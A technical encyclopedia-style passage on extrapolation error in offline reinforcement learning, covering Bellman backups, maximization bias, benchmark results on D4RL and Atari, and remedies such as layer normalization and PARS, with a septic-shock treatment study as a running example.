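# Extrapolation error on unseen actions in offline reinforcement learning

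## Learning to act from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. The program usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead receives a fixed dataset of past interaction, recorded while someone or something else made the decisions, and must derive a decision rule from that data without collecting any more. Some papers call this "batch" reinforcement learning.

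The central difficulty is that a learning program has to estimate how good actions would have been even when the dataset does not contain them. Researchers call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error, and much of the work on offline methods is aimed at limiting it. A related problem appears when developers fine-tune language models against a reward model, a network trained to score outputs.

Learning only from old data makes sense when trial and error is dangerous or expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a network controller, which cannot overload a production backbone to discover a better way of routing traffic.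 Training a dialogue system by trial and error is expensive because every trial needs a live human. Hospitals, websites and robotics laboratories already hold large records of decisions and their results, and these records can serve new purposes. In an example from Levine and colleagues, a cooking robot might learn to make onion and carrot soup from its experience with two other soups.

### A patient as a decision process

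Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. Randomized trials offer little guidance on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a rule from the electronic records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals.

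Each hospital stay is divided into one-hour steps, up to a limit of 120. The *state*, s, describes the patient at a given hour. It consists of 14 changing measurements, including vital signs and laboratory results, and fixed facts such as age. The *action*, a, is whether to start vasopressin. The *reward*, r, is a number that combines survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose. A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state, so a policy might start vasopressin with probability 0.1 in one state and 0.9 in another.

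Together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, these elements make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in the field. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Hospital records satisfy this assumption only roughly. For instance, the data used by Kalimouttou and colleagues did not include the source of the infection, which may well affect what happens next.

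The aim is to maximize the expected *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Kalimouttou and colleagues set it at 0.99 per hour, so a reward 24 hours away counts for 79 percent of its full value and a reward 120 hours away for 30 percent. They repeated the analysis at 0.95, where a reward 24 hours away counts for only 29 percent. The link between following the learned rule and survival was then weaker and no longer statistically significant.

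### Estimating value by bootstrapping

Many methods find a good policy indirectly, by first learning a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy π afterwards. Papers also call it a value function or a critic. If the Q-function is accurate, it is easy to improve the policy by favoring the actions with higher values in each state.

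The Q-function has a recursive structure. The value of an action now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E( Q(s′, a′) )

This is the Bellman equation, where E is an average over the possible next states s′ and the next actions a′ that the policy π would choose there. To learn with this equation, an algorithm takes one recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), computes the right-hand side with its current estimates, and moves Q(s, a) toward the result. This step is called a *Bellman backup*, and the computed value is its target.

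The target contains another value estimate, so the algorithm trains one estimate toward another, which is called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping lets an algorithm learn from single transitions without waiting for a patient's final outcome, and use information from one patient's stay to improve the estimates for another's. If the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action and computes the averages exactly, repeated backups converge to the policy's true Q-function. The proof of convergence does not cover practical versions that use neural networks.

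*Q-learning*, one of the oldest algorithms of this kind, aims straight at the best possible policy. It replaces the average over next actions with a maximum:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′

Suppose the reward in the current hour is 1, and in the next hour's state the Q-function assigns 40 to starting vasopressin and 30 to waiting. Q-learning uses the larger value, so its target is 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6. An algorithm evaluating a policy that starts the drug with probability 0.1 would use the weighted average of the two values, 31, so its target would be 1 + 0.99 × 31 ≈ 31.7. Neither calculation uses the action the doctor took in that next hour.

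The maximum is trivial to find with two actions, but no algorithm can check every possible value of a continuous action, such as a drug dose or the forces on a robot's joints. *Actor-critic* methods therefore alternate between training two networks, a critic, which is a Q-function, and an actor, which is a policy network that outputs actions. Training adjusts the actor toward actions to which the critic assigns high values. The critic learns the value of the actor's current behavior, using actions from the actor in its backup targets. In the version that Levine and colleagues set out, the actor's updates use states from the dataset but replace the recorded actions with the actor's own.

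### What the records contain

None of these backups requires the data to come from the policy being learned, so the simplest offline method is ordinary Q-learning without collecting new data. Levine and colleagues describe this approach and warn that not all such methods work.

The *behavior policy*, written μ here, is the policy that collected the dataset. It is often a mixture. In the hospital case, it combines the habits of all the clinicians whose decisions entered the records. Nobody wrote this combined policy down, so an algorithm that needs it must estimate it from the data. The *support* of the behavior policy in a given state is the set of actions that it takes there with more than negligible probability. An *unseen action* is one that is absent, or nearly absent, from the data for a given state. An action can be common in the dataset and still be unseen in a particular state. For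 example, clinicians may give vasopressin thousands of times but almost never to a patient with mild shock. When actions are continuous, the exact action under consideration will hardly ever occur in the data, so it is more useful to ask whether the data contain anything close to it.

The vasopressin study shows how far a learned policy can move from its data. Kalimouttou and colleagues applied their rule to 10,217 patients from other hospitals. Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31 percent of these patients, and the rule would have started it in 87 percent. The rule would also have started it earlier in the illness. A quarter of its starts fell at norepinephrine doses of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute or less, whereas a quarter of the clinicians' starts fell at or below 0.17. Many of the rule's choices therefore match what clinicians sometimes did in similar situations, but a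 good part of them have fewer examples in the data.

After statistical adjustment, patients whose care matched the rule had about 19 percent lower odds of dying in hospital. This is encouraging, but the comparison is observational, and the researchers did not test the rule on new patients. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also applied an offline method, to steroid dosing in daily steps. According to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care, most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

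### Why not simply imitate?

A more cautious approach is *behavior cloning*, which treats the dataset as worked examples. A network learns to predict the recorded action from the state, just as an image classifier learns to predict a label from an image. Behavior cloning doesn't need rewards, a Q-function or bootstrapping.

A policy cloned faithfully from the average clinician's decisions performs like the average clinician, which is of little use if the goal is to do better. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues cite evidence in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that current dosing of fluids and blood-pressure drugs is suboptimal and probably harms some patients. Cloning only the best episodes, such as the top tenth by return, can help, but in medicine those episodes may simply belong to the patients who were least ill.

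Selecting whole episodes also misses improvements that no single episode contains. Suppose one recorded path leads from A to B and another from B to C. No episode goes from A to C, so there is none to copy. Learning a Q-function can still recover the route, because Bellman backups carry the value of reaching C back to B, and from B to A. Researchers call this *stitching*.

Even a learner that copies a perfect expert can accumulate mistakes over a long task. A small slip can take it into states that the expert never visited, where its training provides no guidance and it makes further mistakes. Levine and colleagues give the standard result that if the learner errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. The bound would grow only as Hε if the learner could visit states itself and ask the expert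 what to do there. For 120 hourly decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 14.4 and 0.12 mistakes, leaving aside a constant. These are worst-case bounds, and in many real tasks a slip does little lasting harm.

Offline reinforcement learning does not always outperform behavioral cloning. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that it can do significantly better under specific but common conditions, such as sparse rewards or noisy data. They also showed that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can produce a better policy than cloning an expert, especially on long tasks.

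### Measuring the distance between policies

Several remedies for extrapolation error depend on a number for how far one policy has moved from another. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a learned policy π and a behavior policy μ in a state s, it is

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(a | s) · ln( π(a | s) / μ(a | s) )

where the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

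Suppose that in some state clinicians start vasopressin with probability 0.1 and wait with probability 0.9, while a learned policy gives each action probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51. It would be ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 if the learned policy always started the drug, but only 0.11 if it always waited. The divergence is therefore small when the learned policy gives up a rare action and large when it commits to one, and it becomes infinite if the learned policy gives any probability to an action that the behavior policy never takes. The order of the two policies also matters, since swapping them in the 50–50 case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51.

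### The standard benchmark

Real records make a poor testing ground for new methods, because finding out how a policy performs means running it. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, therefore paired fixed datasets with simulators: a method trains on the dataset alone, and researchers then run the finished policy in the simulator. The tasks include locomotion, with simple simulated bodies named Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and navigation, as in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must walk through a maze and earns a reward only on reaching the goal. The locomotion datasets come in grades. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, and "medium" data from an agent whose training stopped partway. "Medium-replay" holds everything that agent experienced on the way to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker data in equal parts. Results appear as a normalized score:

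score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 100 matches an expert. The expert reference is the return of a fully trained agent for locomotion tasks and an estimate of the maximum possible score for AntMaze. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135, so a policy with an average return of 5,000 scores 42.5.

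Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark. They rebuilt its tasks because the original software is no longer maintained. Their results suggest when imitation falls short. In one large AntMaze task, behavior cloning scored 20.0, and cloning the best tenth of episodes scored 22.7. An actor-critic method called AWAC reached 86.7, but another offline method scored only 20.7. On their new Hopper datasets, all six methods averaged between 94 and 97, with plain cloning in the middle. Each figure averages the best checkpoints from three training runs, which somewhat inflates every score, since finding the best checkpoint requires access to the simulator.

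An offline method must sometimes choose different actions from the behavior policy to do reliably better than its data, and it relies only on a learned Q-function to identify which of those actions are improvements. The Q-function can be badly wrong about unseen actions, and the method cannot try them to check the estimates.

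## How an unseen action corrupts the value estimates

Every Bellman backup trains the network's output for a recorded pair (s, a) toward the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action chosen by the learned policy. If the dataset doesn't contain (s′, a′) or a pair close to it, the network's output for (s′, a′) is never trained directly. Any error in that output still enters the target and becomes part of the estimate for (s, a), even though the dataset contains that pair.

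Levine and colleagues point out that unfamiliar actions cause the trouble during training, since both states in a backup come from the dataset. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the finished policy runs and drifts away from the states in the dataset. Training also worsens the mismatch between the policy's actions and those in the dataset, because a policy that favors high estimates learns to choose any unseen action whose estimated value is far too high.

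### A worked example

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, a and b, but the dataset contains only a. Action a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0, and both return to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of always choosing a is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

A backup that used only the recorded action would have the target 1 + 0.9 × Q(a), and repeated backups would settle at the correct value of 10. Q-learning takes the maximum over both actions, so its target also depends on Q(b). The network computes both values with largely the same weights, so training that raises Q(a) can easily raise Q(b) too. Suppose Q(b) stays exactly 1 above Q(a). The target is then 1 + 0.9 × (Q(a) + 1), and the estimate for a settles at 19. The learned policy chooses b, which has an estimated value of 20, and earns no reward.

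At that point the training loss is zero, and no check against the recorded transitions would reveal that the estimate for a is nearly twice the true value.

The outcome is worse if the gap between the two actions grows with the values themselves. If Q(b) is always 1.05 times Q(a), the estimate for a settles at about 18. At 1.1 times, it settles at 100. At 1.2 times, the target is 1 + 1.08 × Q(a), which has no positive fixed point, so every backup raises the estimate. Starting from zero, it passes 570 after 50 backups and 27,000 after 100. The estimate diverges whenever the ratio reaches 1/γ, which is 1.11 here. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the vasopressin study, overrating b by little more than 1 percent would be enough. The ratio would not stay constant in a real network, but the example shows that a small error can make the estimates diverge.

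### Why the maximum turns noise into overestimation

The network in this example overestimates the value of b. It could just as easily have underestimated it, but that would have done no harm because b would never have been the maximum.

If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, every estimate is unbiased, but the largest has an expected value of about 1.54. With two actions the figure is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51. Bootstrapping then multiplies the bias. If errors of the same size recur at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, ten actions worth 0 end up with an estimated value of about 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or 13.9.

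This is *maximization bias*, which statisticians also call the optimizer's curse. Thrun and Schwartz first investigated it in Q-learning in 1993, for errors spread evenly over an interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives a more general result. Suppose that m actions have the same true value, that the errors in their estimates add up to zero, and that the average squared error is C. The largest estimate then exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is one third. The result holds whatever the source of the errors, even if they are not independent.

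The same researchers also produced the bias without noise. They gave ten actions identical true values that varied smoothly with the state, then fitted a separate polynomial to each action's exact values at a few sampled states. Each action's sampled states had a gap in a different place. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value at almost every state. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sampled point but was less accurate between them.

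Overestimation does no harm if it raises all values equally, since the ranking of the actions stays the same. In practice the errors differ between actions, which can make the ranking wrong, and bootstrapping spreads these errors to earlier states.

The classic remedy for overestimation, Double Q-learning, trains two Q-functions and uses one to select the best next action and the other to evaluate it. If an error in the first function ranks an action too high, the second provides an independent estimate of its value. Double DQN, the widely used neural-network version, uses a delayed copy of the same network as its second function. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the errors of the two remain correlated and some overestimation persists. Their version, which trains two functions on each other's evaluations, overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed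 it on 47 of 57 Atari games.

Those agents could all collect new data. Offline learning adds a second difficulty, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, because the action with the highest estimate may lie outside the data. Two networks that learn from the same records can easily make the same mistake about an action that neither has seen. Continuous actions give the maximization even more unseen actions to choose from. In the experiments of *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions had an average size of 0.6 to 0.8 of the possible maximum, while policies that only maximized the learned values almost always chose actions at the edge of the allowed range.

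### Definition and causes

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They define it as the error in value learning caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions that the current policy would visit. It enters a backup when the policy selects an action a′ in the next state s′ and the pair (s′, a′) is unlikely under the data or missing from it. They give three related causes.

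The first is *absent data*. If the dataset has nothing near (s′, a′), the estimate there can be arbitrarily bad.

Another cause is *model bias*. A backup averages over the next states in the dataset, which may not appear in their true proportions. Suppose a drug is equally likely to lead to recovery, worth 100, or no improvement, worth 0. If the dataset contains three uses of the drug in some state and all three patients recovered, the estimate will be 100 when the true value is 50. This can happen with actions that are in the dataset, so the original definition of extrapolation error covers somewhat more than unseen actions.

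The remaining cause is *training mismatch*. Training minimizes the average error over the dataset, so common actions count for more than rare ones. If clinicians waited in 99 percent of the recorded hours, the network will mostly learn to value waiting accurately, but a policy that usually starts the drug depends on estimates learned from the other 1 percent. An algorithm can give the rare records more weight, but this does not help when the actions the policy prefers are missing from the dataset.

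When the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, Fujimoto and colleagues can write the error exactly. Let Q be the true value of a policy π and Q̂ the value that the algorithm learns for it from the dataset. The error ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a) is then

ε(s, a) = Σ ( p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a) ) · ( r + γV̂(s′) ) + γ · E( ε(s′, a′) )

Here p is the true probability of each next state, p̂ is its frequency in the dataset, and V̂(s′) is the average of Q̂(s′, a′) over the policy's actions. The sum runs over next states, and E averages over next states under p and the policy's actions there. The first term is new error, caused by the difference between p̂ and p for this action. The second is error carried over from the next step. A negative ε means overestimation.

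The entry for an unseen action never changes from its initial value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset therefore behaves as if every unseen action ended the episode with a reward equal to that initial value. In the two-action example, suppose every entry in the table starts at 50. Q̂(b) stays at 50, and Q̂(a) becomes 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. The learned policy always chooses b, which actually gives no reward, so the true values are 0 for b and 1 for choosing a once and b from then on. The error is −50 for b and −45 for a. The dataset describes a perfectly, so the first term is zero for a, and its whole error is the inherited part, 0.9 times the error for b.

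Starting the table at 0 would have avoided the problem, since the estimate for b would never have exceeded the estimate for a. This fix doesn't carry over to a neural network, which has no separate entry for b, so training on a can also change the estimate for b.

The formula also shows that a policy can be evaluated without error under any reward function if and only if the frequencies in the data match the true probabilities for every state and action the policy would visit. One record of each such pair is enough in a deterministic environment, but an exact match may take infinitely many records in a stochastic one.

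A more recent derivation, in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026), starts from the gap between the best achievable value and the learned estimate. The best policy and the learned policy may choose different actions, so the formula includes the difference between the two policies as well as the difference between true and recorded transitions. It ends with the same inherited term.

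### How errors accumulate over training

The table formula describes where the estimates end up. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, follow the errors from one round of training to the next and call the problem *bootstrapping error*. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error after round k, meaning the distance between the current estimate and the best achievable value. Let δₖ(s, a) be the new error from round k, the distance between the network's output and a correctly computed backup of the previous estimates. Then

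ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max E( ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ), with the maximum taken over all actions a′

Each round discounts the old errors and adds new ones. If the new error never exceeded 1 for any state and action, the total error could not exceed 1/(1 − γ) in the long run, which is 10 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Training keeps the new error small on recorded pairs, but the maximum in the formula also includes unseen actions, where nothing keeps the error small.

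The researchers mapped this spread in a small grid world where the task was to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left. The behavior policy headed for the bottom-right and only occasionally tried something else. Ordinary backups carried large errors from the rarely visited parts of the grid into the well-covered ones. Backups that used only the behavior policy's own actions spread much less error, but they estimated the values of that policy, which headed for the wrong corner.

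Some error would accumulate even with perfect data. The experiments in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) used datasets that covered states and actions uniformly, so unseen actions needed no special treatment. Q-learning with one-step backups still accumulated large errors on long tasks, and larger networks or lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Large errors in an offline Q-function are therefore not necessarily caused by unseen actions.

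### Early experiments with fixed datasets

To find out how much damage extrapolation error does in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues used DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on the Hopper locomotion task. One DDPG agent supplied the data and a second one, starting from a random network, learned from those data without ever acting. They compared three arrangements:

- **Final buffer:** the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise in its actions, and the second then learned from everything it had recorded.
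- **Concurrent:** both agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing dataset, but only the first one chose actions, with a little noise.
- **Imitation:** a fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded a million steps for the second agent.

The second agent performed significantly worse than the first in all three arrangements. The researchers also ran its policy from recorded situations to measure its actual returns, and found that the critic's estimates were unstable or diverged in every arrangement.

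The concurrent result is the most surprising. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet there was a large gap between them in all five trials. Only the first agent's value estimates stayed stable. On the imitation data, the second agent failed to learn, although these data came from the best policy. It soon moved away from the expert's actions toward others with high value estimates, and the dataset contained no examples of those actions going badly. Behavior cloning, which uses no value estimates, did best on the same data.

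Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with soft actor-critic (SAC), a more recent algorithm, trained on expert data for HalfCheetah. The returns were negative, even though a body that stayed still would score about zero. The learned Q-values were so large that the researchers plotted their logarithms. Larger datasets did not solve the problem.

Levine and colleagues use the term "unlearning" for these runs, in which the return first improves and then falls sharply as training continues. The drop resembles overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples, but more data normally reduces overfitting and did not help here. The two-action example shows why, since a million more records of a would provide no information about b.

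The failure also occurs outside locomotion tasks. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, and the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average. However, strong and growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 games, so it cannot fully explain the failure.

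Ostrovski and colleagues isolated the role of bootstrapping by training the passive network on the active network's targets. The overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but is not its root cause. A network can have accurate values for the recorded actions and still wrongly rank an unseen action above them, which is enough to make the policy choose the wrong action.

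Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has two states, two actions, and a dataset containing the optimal action in each state once. They applied an older method that estimates an action's value from the states where it was recorded and bootstraps only from recorded actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, it correctly learns values of 5.26 for the first state's action and 4.74 for the second's. But each action appears in only one state, so the method assigns it the same value in the other. The policy therefore chooses the first action everywhere, even in the second state, where the dataset contains the optimal action. The error arises entirely when the policy picks an action, not during training.

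Ordinary algorithms can sometimes work on fixed data. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a replication of the final-buffer setup on three locomotion tasks. TD3, a successor of DDPG that uses the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets, clearly outperformed both offline DDPG and the policy that had collected the data. It roughly matched BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues' specialized offline method. Some of the original failure therefore came from weaknesses of DDPG.

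The breadth of the data matters too. Kumar and colleagues found that TD3 often did well on data from a random policy, which tries all actions equally, but failed on near-optimal data. *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports HalfCheetah results that fit this pattern. On random data, plain SAC scored 28.3, while CQL, which deliberately lowers the values of unseen actions, scored 19.1. On data from an agent's entire training history, SAC scored 78.5 and CQL 76.6, though SAC's results varied much more between runs. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes the ExORL project, in which ordinary algorithms outperformed specialized offline ones on data from agents that had explored widely without pursuing any reward.

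### Why acting corrects the error

An agent that can act can correct an overestimate by trying the action. In the two-action example, the estimates had settled at 19 for a and 20 for b. An online agent would choose b, receive no reward, and add that transition to its data. The next target for b would be 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is below 19, so the agent would switch to a. If the network can fit both actions, the estimates then fall toward their true values of 10 for a and 9 for b.

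Overestimates can even be useful online because, as Fujimoto and colleagues note, they lead the agent to collect data where its estimates are uncertain, much like deliberately optimistic exploration strategies. An underestimate is harder to correct because the agent has no reason to choose the action unless it is deliberately exploring.

The correction is incomplete. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN, an online algorithm, consistently overestimated values in six Atari games they examined. In two of the games the overestimates became extreme, and scores dropped when this began.

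In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent act too, and mixed some of its own transitions into its training data. The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when these transitions made up 10 to 20 percent of the data, and disappeared when they made up half.

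## What makes the error large or small: network, data and training

Most Q-functions in offline reinforcement learning are plain networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. An action that keeps moving in one direction eventually passes the last kink of every unit. After that, each unit stays either on or off and the whole network becomes a linear function, as Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*.

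Beyond the recorded actions, the estimated value continues along roughly the slope it had at the edge of the data. Suppose the allowed actions run from −1 to 1, but the recorded ones only from −0.4 to 0.4. If the estimated value is 10 at 0.4 and rises by 5 per unit, a straight line reaches 13 at the action 1, even if the true value drops sharply after 0.5. A downward slope would do no harm, but a robot's action has many dimensions, and an upward slope in just one of them can mislead the policy.

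*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* distinguishes unseen actions inside the *convex hull* of the recorded actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages, from those outside it. The network has data on several sides of an action inside the hull, but nothing keeps its value estimates from rising too high for actions outside it.

In the same paper, a small regression experiment shows the effect. The researchers trained an ordinary network on a cone-shaped function that rises from the center of a square, using only points within half a unit of the center. The network's output kept rising outside this circle and was highest there. The cone's formula also keeps rising there, so the experiment shows how a network continues a trend but doesn't measure how large the error can be.

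### When the target rises faster than the estimate

Linear extrapolation also helps to explain why value estimates can grow without limit. Let x be a recorded state and action, and x* the next state with the action that the policy would choose there. The error that training tries to remove is u = r + γQ(x*) − Q(x). A small training step with learning rate η changes both estimates, because they share the same weights:

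Q(x) rises by η · G(x, x) · u

Q(x*) rises by η · G(x*, x) · u

Here G is the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how strongly a training step on one input affects the output for another. Combining the two lines gives the error after the step:

new error = u · ( 1 + η · ( γG(x*, x) − G(x, x) ) )

If γG(x*, x) is larger than G(x, x), every step increases the error it was supposed to reduce, which Yue and colleagues call *self-excitation*. The threshold is the same as in the two-action example, where the estimates diverged once the ratio between them reached 1/γ.

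In an ordinary two-layer network, the output at one distant point changed about 4.5 times as much as the output at the training point. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step that raises the recorded estimate by 1 would raise the target by about 4.5, so the gap would grow by about 3.5. The output changes more at distant points because the network is linear there, and a small change in slope has a larger effect further out. The actions with the highest estimates also tend to settle at the edge of the allowed range, so the backups keep using the same distant points.

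For a whole dataset, the inner bracket of the formula becomes a matrix, and the estimates diverge if its largest eigenvalue is positive. This held in tests with different discount factors. The researchers also predicted when training would fail in a toy task with 100 recorded transitions and no rewards, where every true value is zero. Using training steps 450 to 500, they calculated that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and the network crashed at that step.

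The analysis assumes that the policy's preferred actions have stopped changing. It also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the Q-function that most practical algorithms use to compute their targets. Using this copy makes divergence less likely.

### Layer normalization

*Layer normalization* rescales the values in a hidden layer to have zero mean and a fixed spread, usually before they pass through the ReLU units. A very large input therefore produces hidden values of the same size as a moderate one. Yue and colleagues show for a two-layer network that G(x*, x) grows without limit as x* moves away from the data, but stays below a constant if the network uses layer normalization. This limits the effect that a training step on a recorded action can have on a distant one.

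Layer normalization helps most when data are scarce. The researchers kept a random 1 percent of the transitions in nine D4RL locomotion datasets, and the values diverged in every offline method they tested. Layer normalization raised CQL's total score over the nine tasks from 50 to 300, and that of TD3+BC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, from 70 to 228. Even CQL's improved total averages only about 33 per task. On the full datasets, layer normalization made little difference.

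Layer normalization alone raised one method's average score on the full AntMaze datasets from 29.6 to 73.1. Also sampling successful episodes more often raised it to 80.8. Two other common techniques, dropout and weight decay, did not stop the divergence.

Even when training does not diverge, the policy may rank actions incorrectly. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, the actions with the highest estimates stayed near the edge of the allowed range with or without layer normalization. On medium Hopper data, their average size was 0.95 of the maximum without it and 0.94 with it. Normalization limits how high the estimates for actions far from the data can go, but it does not push them below the estimates for recorded actions.

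### PARS: making distant values fall

That paper's method, PARS, is designed to make the estimates decrease outside the convex hull. The paper argues that a network cannot learn the true trend there, so it is safer if the highest estimate always belongs to an action within the data. Because of this deliberate bias, PARS will tend to miss a better action outside the hull.

One of the two changes PARS makes to TD3+BC is to multiply all rewards by a large constant while using layer normalization. The best policy stays the same, but small differences between actions correspond to larger differences in value, and the network needs finer internal features to fit them. Training on a recorded action then has less effect on the estimates for distant actions. Since a new network's outputs start near zero, those estimates stay low while the estimates for recorded actions rise. In the cone experiment,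 multiplying the function by 100 clearly lowered the predictions outside the circle, but only with layer normalization.

The other change is a penalty on actions the agent could never take. PARS samples actions 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed range and trains their values toward the lowest possible return, the scaled minimum reward divided by 1 − γ. The estimates then have to decrease somewhere between the data and these impossible actions. Performance suffered when the penalized actions were too close to the allowed range.

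| Average score | TD3+BC | Best of ten earlier methods | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (8 datasets) | 20.5 | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| Robot hand (8 datasets) | 64.7 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Locomotion (12 datasets) | 58.2 | 76.3 | 77.3 |

The largest gains were on the two datasets from the biggest maze, where PARS scored 66.4 and 51.4 and none of these ten methods exceeded 22.4. The best method built specifically to reach goals scored 56.6 and 54.6, beating PARS on the second dataset. On the locomotion tasks, PARS was barely ahead of the best earlier method. PARS also uses an ensemble of 4 to 10 critics, which helps correct errors inside the hull, so the two changes do not account for the whole improvement over TD3+BC. The reward scaling relies on positive values, so tasks with mostly negative rewards need an adjustment first.

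The penalty had almost no effect when added to IQL, as one would expect, because IQL's backups never evaluate unseen actions. Reward scaling with layer normalization still raised IQL's score in one large maze from 45.4 to 60.4, so some of the benefit of this combination probably comes from a better fit to the recorded actions, not from better behavior outside the data.

### Two conflicting results on Atari

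The same algorithm can succeed on one dataset and fail on another. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported that ordinary algorithms could perform about as well as an agent that learned online. They were trained on everything a DQN agent had recorded while learning to play an Atari game, about 50 million transitions per game.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a DQN agent for 10 million steps, stopped its training, and used it to record 10 million new transitions in each of nine games. Three ordinary algorithms performed poorly on these data, including two that had done well in the earlier study. Even the best generally scored below the policy that collected the data.

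In 80 percent of episodes, the agent chose a random action 20 percent of the time, so about 16 percent of all actions were random if the episodes were of similar length. Every action therefore appeared many times in the dataset, but rarely in any particular situation.

The two studies differ in the amount of data and the number of policies that produced it. The earlier data came from an agent that tried different actions as it improved from a beginner to a skilled player. Ostrovski and colleagues provide evidence on which difference matters more. They copied a partly trained agent and continued to train the copy without letting it act. In one version, the original agent stopped learning but kept supplying new transitions from its fixed policy. The copy's performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, although it had started with the same network as the original. In another version,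 the copy learned from a fixed set of a million transitions, recorded while the original agent was still learning. Its performance also fell, but more slowly.

A steady supply of new data from one policy was thus worse than a limited set from several. More data still helped in a separate test, where giving the passive agent a larger store of past transitions narrowed the gap, though it mostly delayed the decline. The two Atari results are therefore compatible, since ordinary algorithms can work on very large datasets from many policies, but a single policy leaves too many alternative actions untested.

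More data of the same kind may never cover the missing actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a cautious operator who always replaces a worn machine early. Even a long record of this operator's decisions contains little about what happens when a badly worn machine keeps running.

### Separating the causes

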